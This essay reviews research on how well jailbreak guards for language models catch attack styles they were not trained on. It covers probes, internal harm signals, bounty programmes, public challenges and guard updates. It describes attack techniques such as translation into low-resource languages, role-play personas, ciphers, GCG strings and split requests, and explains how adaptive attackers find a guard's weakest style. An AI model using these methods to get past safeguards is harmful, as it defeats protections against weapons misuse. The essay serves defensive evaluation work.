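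Specialised training doesn't always have this effect. The 2025 paper concluded that general ability matters more than specialised training, but in *BELLS-O* the best specialised guards matched the best general-purpose models on plain prompts. These guards had learned to recognise harmful content, whereas LLM Guard and PIGuard had learned to recognise attacks. What a guard learns to recognise seems to depend heavily on whether its training labels mark harmful content or attacks.

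*BELLS-O* didn't run the content guards on disguised prompts, and neither benchmark could include Anthropic's classifiers, which aren't available to outsiders as a separate product. So the crossed test is missing for the guards most likely to have been trained on transformations of labelled harmful requests. Fomin does report results for one content guard, Llama Guard, which caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. It evidently recognised harm in plain language but often missed it when it was disguised, the reverse of the pattern in LLM Guard.

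### Traces of the writer

Whoever wrote an example can also introduce surface cues. For instance, guards that classify answers can treat polite refusal as a sign of safety. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful answer can change a guard's verdict to harmless, even though the harmful content remains.

Synthetic data may carry a subtler cue, the style of the model that generated it. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model acting as a guard caught 97% of the harmful prompts, well ahead of every other system. A modified Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test. After a different model paraphrased the 380 synthetic prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. *BELLS-O* suggests that the guard may have picked up traces of the related model's writing style. The effect is small,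 about 33 prompts out of 1,100, and was seen in only one guard.

A guard can also learn to recognise a model's prose during training if that model writes all the harmful examples and people write most of the harmless ones. If the same model rewrote the examples, every transformed copy would carry the same cue, so adding more transformations wouldn't remove it. Sharma and colleagues largely avoid this problem by generating both harmful and harmless examples, although their extra pool of human-written material is all harmless.

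A guard that relied heavily on a generator's style would catch synthetic attacks much more often than human-written ones. The difference seems small for plain requests. After the paraphrasing in *BELLS-O*, 20 of 24 systems caught synthetic prompts more often than other prompts, but the median difference was only 2.8 points.

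## Whether attack styles share something a guard can learn

A guard can catch a new kind of attack only if the attack has something in common with the guard's training data. That could be the harmful request itself, which a disguise by definition leaves unchanged. It could be the mechanism inside the protected model that makes it answer instead of refusing. Or it could be one of the smaller techniques that attackers combine in a prompt, such as an invented persona or an instruction never to refuse.

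Suppose a chatbot isn't allowed to give out lemon cake recipes. One attacker pretends to be a retired chef's grandson and asks for the recipe, and another asks for it in Zulu. Both prompts make the same request, but they probably work for different reasons, since the story gives the model a reason to help, while the Zulu prompt works because the model had little safety training in that language. The two prompts have no technique in common, but a third attacker can combine them by translating the grandson's question into Zulu.

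### Predicting which attacks will succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks share a mechanism. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests, tried the prompts on five small open models, and had another model judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. They then trained probes on each model's activity at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. Half of the examples were successful attacks, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

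When the same methods appeared in training and testing, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and withheld one at a time from training. Mean accuracy on the withheld method was typically below 70%. Many probes did worse than guessing, and only a few passed 80%. The probes transferred consistently better on one model, a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

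Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. They may be right, but their probes could also have failed on new methods for a simpler reason. On the Gemma model, the best method worked 35% of the time and the median method 4%. A probe could do well on familiar methods by recognising each one and learning how often it worked, which wouldn't help with a new method. Some probes also had few successful attacks to learn from. On the smallest Llama, even the best method worked only about 42 times in 300. The median success rate on Mistral was 26%, so its probes may have transferred better partly because they had more successful attacks to train on. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there could be a universal feature their probes were too simple to find.

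Shifting a model's activity towards what a probe associated with successful attacks made harmful requests succeed nearly twice as often, so the probes had found something that affects behaviour. The requests were undisguised, which suggests that some of what the probes learned wasn't tied to a particular attack.

These probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, whereas a guard has to recognise whether a request is harmful. All 300 requests were harmful, so a guard should flag every prompt in the dataset, including the attacks that failed. An accuracy of 65% in this test therefore doesn't mean a guard would miss 35% of attacks. A guard that recognised harmful requests could catch all 35 methods even if each worked differently.

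### Harm and refusal inside a model

A model's internal signal of harm can remain after an attack stops the model from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, describes separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which are patterns of activity that strengthen or weaken with each concept. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models judged the instructions harmful.

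Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A detector called Latent Guard is based on this signal. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between the two signals in certain layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

Attacks with unrelated mechanisms could share a harm signal that a detector can use. But *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that effective jailbreaks reduced this signal, by amounts that differed between attack types. A detector that relies on this signal in the protected model will probably do worst on the attacks that reduce it most.

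### A defence trained on plain requests

If the request is the shared signal, training on undisguised harmful requests should help against disguised ones. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, report a striking result of this kind. Their defence isn't a separate guard, because it changes how the protected model processes a prompt so that the model itself refuses more attacks. It acts on attention heads, components of a language model that each gather information from earlier in the text. The method selects 20% of the heads and multiplies the output of each by

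*α* = exp(ln 5 · tanh *z*),

where *z* is calculated from the head's own activity at that point in the prompt. Since tanh *z* lies between −1 and 1, *α* lies between 1/5 and 5. The method can turn a head up or down by a factor of up to five, but it doesn't alter the model's original settings.

Obidov and colleagues used only 30 training examples, half of them harmful. They paired the harmful prompts with refusals and the harmless ones with the model's normal answers. In the main version, the harmful examples were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five prompts from GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply. This version rejected an average of 96.58% of harmful prompts across nine types of attack and five models. A version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44%, so including disguised attacks in training made almost no difference.

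However, the models already rejected 71.2% of these prompts without any defence. The table averages the published results over the five models.

| Type of attack | Rejected with no defence | Rejected after training on plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 90.4% | 99.3% |
| Six automated searches for strings to add, including GCG | 74.1% | 96.7% |
| Human-written jailbreak | 57.2% | 94.4% |
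| PAIR (another model rewords the request) | 48.9% | 93.8% |

The improvement on the last two rows is large, and the model wasn't just refusing everything. It refused 10.3% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 8.6% before. DeepSeek, one of the five models, rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests, but only 72.8% after training that included some of those jailbreaks. The plain requests contained no disguises, so the model couldn't have learned from them that disguise was a sign of harm.

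But the attacks were fairly easy to read. Six of the nine types add strings to a request that usually remains in plain English, and none uses a cipher or a translation. The researchers also tuned the method's settings on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, so the jailbreaks and GCG attacks weren't completely new to the version trained on plain requests. The results are good evidence that a model's existing response to harm can be strengthened across readable attacks, but they don't show that a separate guard, which may be much smaller than the protected model, would transfer equally well.

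### Twelve families at a fixed threshold

A separate detector trained on similar material did much worse. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a probe on 800 harmful prompts and 800 harmless ones, with no examples from the twelve attack families in their test. When they set the threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users, the probe caught an average of 70.5% of attacks on Llama 2, 68.3% on Llama 3, 50.6% on Mistral and 40.3% on Vicuna. When they aimed to flag only 1% of those harmless prompts, it caught an average of 18.8% to 41.6% of attacks, depending on the model.

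The comparison with AttentionSwitch isn't direct, because the probe gets no credit for attacks the protected model would have refused anyway. The twelve attack families were also more varied, including translation into Zulu and requests split into pieces.

Transfer was uneven across attack families. Tehabsim and colleagues tested another detector, MTK, which compares the model's internal activity on a prompt, in each layer, with its activity on 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. These are the shares of attacks MTK caught in four of the families at the 5% target.

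| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a string of characters to a template) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu translation | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates automatically) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |

An attack family that MTK caught easily on one model could be nearly undetectable on another. MTK therefore wasn't relying on a signal of harm that was equally clear across all attacks and models.

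The 500 prompts in the SAA row share the same request and template and differ mainly in the added string. They are therefore closer to one example than to 500, and the result is less precise than it looks. With the test prompts fixed, detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the reference prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues therefore also tested 850 different requests. The string hid most of these from MTK on both Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the weakness wasn't limited to the original request.

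They also tested whether giving MTK examples of one attack family helped it recognise the others. They replaced 200 of its harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts and reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts.

| Model | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-style references | Other 11 families: control | Other 11 families: SAA-style references |
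|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new references greatly improved detection of SAA on three models but didn't noticeably improve detection of other attack families on those models. On Mistral, they worsened detection of both SAA and the other families. If the detector had been learning something common to all attacks, the SAA examples should have helped it detect the other families too.

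A detector that ignores harm and flags text that a language model predicts poorly did better than the probe on SAA. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while the probe caught almost none on three of the four. But the unpredictability detector's average detection rate across the twelve families was only 12% to 25%, because most of the other attacks are written in ordinary prose.

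### New attacks from old parts

Attackers often reuse each other's ideas. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes a method for testing how well models resist jailbreaks, treats most jailbreaks as combinations of several techniques. Some techniques change the request, for example by encoding it. Others add supporting material, such as a persona for the model, invented examples of past compliance or a false claim of authority. Role-play was the most common part of the combined attacks in *Guarding the Guardrails*. It occurred 331 times, including 240 uses of a variant called "Virtual AI".

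If most new attacks combine old techniques, a guard could prepare for them by learning those techniques. A new combination is a smaller change than a new family of attacks.

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) looked for what different attacks have in common inside a model. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers published over two years and recorded the activity that each prompt produced in a middle layer of a Mistral model. They then plotted the prompts along the two directions in which this activity varied most. Prompts from different attack families overlapped substantially, even when their wording was very different.

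The plot is weak evidence that the families share techniques. It shows only two directions, which leave out most of the model's activity, so families that overlap on the plot may be well separated in other directions. The researchers needed 25 directions to keep 73% of the variation. The prompts were also all jailbreaks, so they may have overlapped because they contained harmful requests. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports instead that jailbreaks form distinct clusters by type of attack.

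Kang, Dabas and colleagues also tested whether the overlap helped choose training data. Starting from one prompt, their method repeatedly adds the prompt whose activity is farthest from those already chosen, which avoids near-duplicates. They fine-tuned the Mistral chat model on the selected attacks and harmless instructions, then compared it with a model trained on randomly chosen attacks. Each test set had 2,000 prompts, and one consisted of attacks composed from known techniques.

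| Attacks in training | WildJailbreak, refused: selected | WildJailbreak, refused: random | Composed attacks, refused: selected | Composed attacks, refused: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Choosing varied attacks helped slightly at every size tested. With 100 attacks, choosing varied ones added 37 refusals on WildJailbreak, less than 2% of the test set. Doubling the number of attacks from 50 to 100 helped much more with either method. The comparison counts only refusals of attacks, so it can't show whether the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests in the same style. The results support avoiding redundant training examples, but they don't show that new attacks are mostly recombinations of earlier ones.

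The recombination claim also needs a clear test, because a long enough list of techniques can describe almost any attack after the fact. For example, filling a prompt with hundreds of examples of a model complying could equally count as a new technique or as a larger version of the old technique of inventing one or two examples.

A fair test would fix the list of techniques before the new attacks appear and limit how many can be used to describe each attack. The claim would be doubtful if many successful attacks needed new entries, or if the list described harmless prompts just as well. Even if the claim passed this test, a guard might not benefit. "Encode the request" describes every cipher, but recognising that a message is encoded doesn't show whether the request is harmful.

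### Recognising a persistent attacker

A detector can transfer almost perfectly to unseen attack styles by relying on a signal other than harm. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* had a mean recall of 99.98% on withheld attack families, and it works by detecting users who keep rewording the same demand. It links each query to the user's most similar earlier query if the two are similar enough. Harmless queries mostly stay separate, while repeated attempts to extract a system prompt form a growing cluster. A small neural network then classifies the cluster using only the pattern and strength of the links between queries, not their wording.

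All four attack families produced many related queries, so the training data still contained this pattern when one family was withheld. In use, the network needs a cluster of at least 30 queries, and a separate detector handles queries that arrive before then. An attacker who succeeds on the first try leaves no cluster to classify. Harmless users can also look like persistent attackers. When the researchers mixed attacks with real conversations from WildChat, the full system flagged 3.4% of the harmless queries.

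### What each classifier had to predict

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the systems had different jobs.

| System | What it had to decide | What old and new attacks shared | Result on attacks outside its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues' probes | Will this attack succeed? | A harmful request, which was no help because failed attacks had one too | Mean accuracy typically below 70%, where guessing gives 50% |
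| AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests | Should the model refuse? | A harmful request, usually readable | About 94% to 97% rejected, depending on the type of attack |
| Tehabsim and colleagues' probe | Is this prompt harmful? | A harmful request, sometimes hard to recover | 40% to 71% caught, at a false positive target of 5% |
| Prompt-leakage detector | Is this user trying to extract the system prompt? | The same goal and repeated rewording | 99.98% caught |

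Whether an attack succeeds depends on the protected model as well as the prompt. If a developer retrains a chatbot to refuse the cake request in Zulu, the same prompt now fails, but the correct guard verdict doesn't change. Predictions of attack success can therefore transfer poorly even when recognition of harm transfers well.

Attacks might share a mechanism, techniques or a harmful request. A new attack can use a new mechanism and new techniques, but it must include a harmful request to be the kind of attack these guards are meant to stop. The request is therefore the best thing for a guard to learn, although Tehabsim and colleagues' results show that a detector trained on harmful requests can still miss whole families of attacks.

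None of these experiments trained classifiers to predict both harm and attack success on the same attacks, but Kirch and colleagues' dataset could be extended to do so. A researcher could put 300 harmless requests through the same 35 methods, train one probe to predict harm and another to predict success, and withhold the same method from both. If only the success probe failed on the withheld method, the attacks would share a recognisably harmful request but not a mechanism. If both failed, the harm signal that a probe can detect would seem to depend on the attack method.

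## Attack styles that appear after the guard is trained

A researcher who withholds ciphers from a guard's training data chooses them before knowing how well the guard handles them. An attacker who has already encountered the guard tries disguises, drops the ones it blocks, and keeps the ones that work. The researcher's test estimates how often the guard catches attacks from a fixed collection, while the attacker searches for attacks the guard is likely to miss, whether or not they belong to that collection.

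### How a recall of 95% can fall to 2%

Suppose a tester tries 20 attack styles that are all new to a guard, with equally many attacks in each. The guard catches 99.9% of the attacks in 19 styles and 2% in the last one. Its average recall is

(19 × 99.9% + 2%) / 20 ≈ 95%.

If a share *wᵢ* of attacks uses style *i* and the guard catches a share *rᵢ* of them, recall is Σ *wᵢrᵢ*. The tester set every *wᵢ* to 1/20. In real use, attackers set these weights and can change them once they know what works. For the same guard, recall is 51% when half of all attacks use the weak style and 2% when all of them do.

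The weak style isn't hard to find either. An attacker who tries the 20 styles in random order will reach it after 10.5 attempts on average, and can then post it online for others to use.

A second guard might catch 95% of the attacks in every style. Its average is the same as the first guard's, and a patient attacker will still get something past it, but no style works reliably enough to be worth sharing with other attackers. The average hides this difference. Reporting each guard's catch rate on its worst style would show it, but only among the styles that the tester thought of.

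### Ten months of jailbreaks

One way to avoid hand-picking the new styles is to train a guard on attacks from one period and test it on attacks from the next. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

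Retraining the guard every week reduced the share of later jailbreaks it missed from 4.2% to 0.3% overall, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The result was the same whether people labelled the new prompts or the guard trained on its own verdicts from the week before. Its own verdicts were good enough because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so it had labelled nearly all of them correctly. When the guard started with only one week of human labels and was retrained every two months, training on its own labels brought no improvement.

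The slow change partly reflects how Piet and colleagues built the collection. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on the website JailbreakChat. They drew ten templates a day based on how many votes each had or was gaining, then added a different forbidden question to each. A template popular in the first month could therefore keep appearing for months. They also left out automated attacks and conversations with several turns, and assumed that attackers didn't know about the guard or adapt to it. The rise to 5.5% therefore reflects changes in which jailbreaks are popular among people who aren't trying to beat this particular guard.

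Piet and colleagues also tested the guard on two automated attacks that were not in the collection, AutoDAN and GCG. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. Retraining the guard on its own labels would probably make it worse at detecting these attacks, since it would label most of them harmless and then learn from those labels.

### Noticing that a style is new

A developer can retrain a guard on a new attack style only after noticing it. Piet and colleagues' second detector finds new styles by checking what a prompt does rather than how it looks. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, a language model separates the forbidden question from the text around it. The system then puts ten other forbidden questions in the same place and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the surrounding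 text as a jailbreak.

This detector caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts, several times as many as the guard caught, and raised false alarms on about 1% of the harmless prompts in the main collection. But it works only after the protected model has given a harmful answer, so it is better at finding examples for the next round of training than at stopping the first attack.

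Qian and colleagues look for new attack methods in a sequence of attacks. They compare the protected model's internal activity on each prompt with its activity on *nₖ* reference prompts from each known method *k*, and calculate

*pₖ* = (1 + number of reference prompts at least as unusual as this one) / (*nₖ* + 1).

With 99 reference prompts, a prompt more unusual than all of them gets *pₖ* = 0.01. For each known method, the system averages −log *pₖ* over the last ten prompts. It then takes the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits best, and raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. An attacker who switches from one known method to another should therefore cause few alarms once the last ten prompts all use the new method.

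The system detected 46% of unseen attack sources, and a version that uses the whole history of the sequence detected 65%. When Qian and colleagues added either version to existing guards, it escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The gains are modest, and the method assumes a stream of attacks, whereas a real service receives attacks scattered among far more harmless messages.

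### A commercial guard updated six times

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how Sangfor updated a small guard as its customers met new attack styles. The guard went into service on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, the developers updated it for six threats that it had handled badly: three disguises and three kinds of harmful content. Each update kept the training data from the earlier ones, so the scores show whether learning one disguise helped with later ones. The scores are F1 on prompts taken mostly from real traffic.

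| Version | Added to training | Classical Chinese | Role-play | Mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 72.7 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| Update 1 | Classical Chinese | 96.7 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| Update 4 | Three kinds of harmful content (updates 2 to 4) | 95.2 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| Update 5 | Role-play | 96.4 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| Update 6 | Mathematical symbols | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

Training on classical Chinese did not help the guard recognise requests disguised with mathematical symbols, and training on role-play raised its score on them by about two points. Training on the symbols themselves raised it by 28 points. Two disguises are too few to show what training on dozens would do, but the guard showed little sign of building a general ability to recognise disguised requests from one update to the next.

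The original guard had a different problem with role-play prompts. It caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. After the developers trained it on harmful and harmless requests in the same role-play style, the false positive rate fell to 1.7%, while recall stayed about the same at 97.7%.

An automated update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The 16 to 24 hours exclude the time it takes to notice an attack and collect the 30 or more examples the process needs. Over two months, the automated process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training text, because the language models that write the training data are also weak in such languages.

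### Paying people to break a guard

To find out what determined attackers could do, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. The target was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part over two months. The researchers told participants how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them retry once after learning which of their answers had passed.

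The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine answered more than six questions by that standard. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in total.

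But this was the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't show that a usable guard would have held.

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of the recorded attempts against an improved version that refused only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. It stopped even more of them than the prototype had. They caution that nobody had designed these attacks to beat the new version. The recorded attacks are a fixed set, so a good score on them has the same limits as any other average.

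### A week in public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic tested a more practical guard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by letting anyone try to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's updated announcement, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The most successful strategies included ciphers and role-play, so participants didn't need to invent a new family of attacks to get through.

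The guard came from the same project and covered the same subject as the one that stopped about 95% of synthetic attacks, including attacks with transformations withheld from its training. The two results are compatible because the first is an average over prompts that the researchers wrote in advance, while the second reflects the best attacks that hundreds of people could find in a week.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon could learn that only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the guard unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have retrained the guard and investigated people who kept setting it off.

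### What the second generation changed

Cunningham and colleagues continued to attack the first-generation design and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could split harmful material into parts that each looked harmless, and they could get answers that looked harmless without the question. In both cases, the guards judged part of a conversation without seeing the rest.

The exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, was the first remedy, but it made the guard 50% more expensive to run. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost by having a cheap classifier screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, a probe on the protected model's internal activity does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads those exchanges, and the system combines the two scores:

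*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

Combining them helped because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

Paid testers attacked each version with eight questions. The table counts an attack as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost |
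|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. This version refuses one message in 2,000, which is its clearest improvement over the prototype from the bounty programme. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the protected model.

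The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. If it were as easy to break as the first generation, we would expect 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The combined results for the three newer systems are stronger evidence, with 8 serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first generation's rate. This comparison is still rough because the protected models and some of the questions and payments changed between tests.

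Whether a search finds a jailbreak also depends on who is searching. In the paid programme, no jailbreak got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Slower attacks and faster repairs

Attackers who adapt to a particular guard have defeated guards in commercial use as well as in tests. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak for one of them, Claude Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the controls 19 days later and that Anthropic restored the model with a retrained guard. The new guard blocks the reported technique in over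 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

The 99% figure measures only how well Anthropic repaired a known weakness, so it doesn't show how the guard will handle a new one. The repair also made the guard flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Developers can later relax a guard that is too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5's guards block by about 85%. A test result therefore applies to one version of a guard, which may be in use for only a few weeks.

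Developers reply that a guard only has to make attacks take a lot of effort and give the developer time to respond, even if some attackers succeed. When Anthropic announced the first generation, it argued that the universal jailbreaks that get through take far more effort to find, though it didn't promise to prevent them all. The later tests partly support this. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the first generation, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. However, a single success is a very small sample, and a well-funded group can afford 100 hours of work.

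Sharma and colleagues make a related argument about tasks with many steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, which is roughly the success rate of their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The argument is reasonable for attackers who need a new trick for each question, but it fails against a universal jailbreak because the same method then works for nearly every step.

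Updates help most when attackers post their methods, because the developer can find the posts and retrain the guard within a day or so. An attacker who keeps a method private and uses it sparingly is much harder for the developer to notice, and may get every answer they need before the first update.
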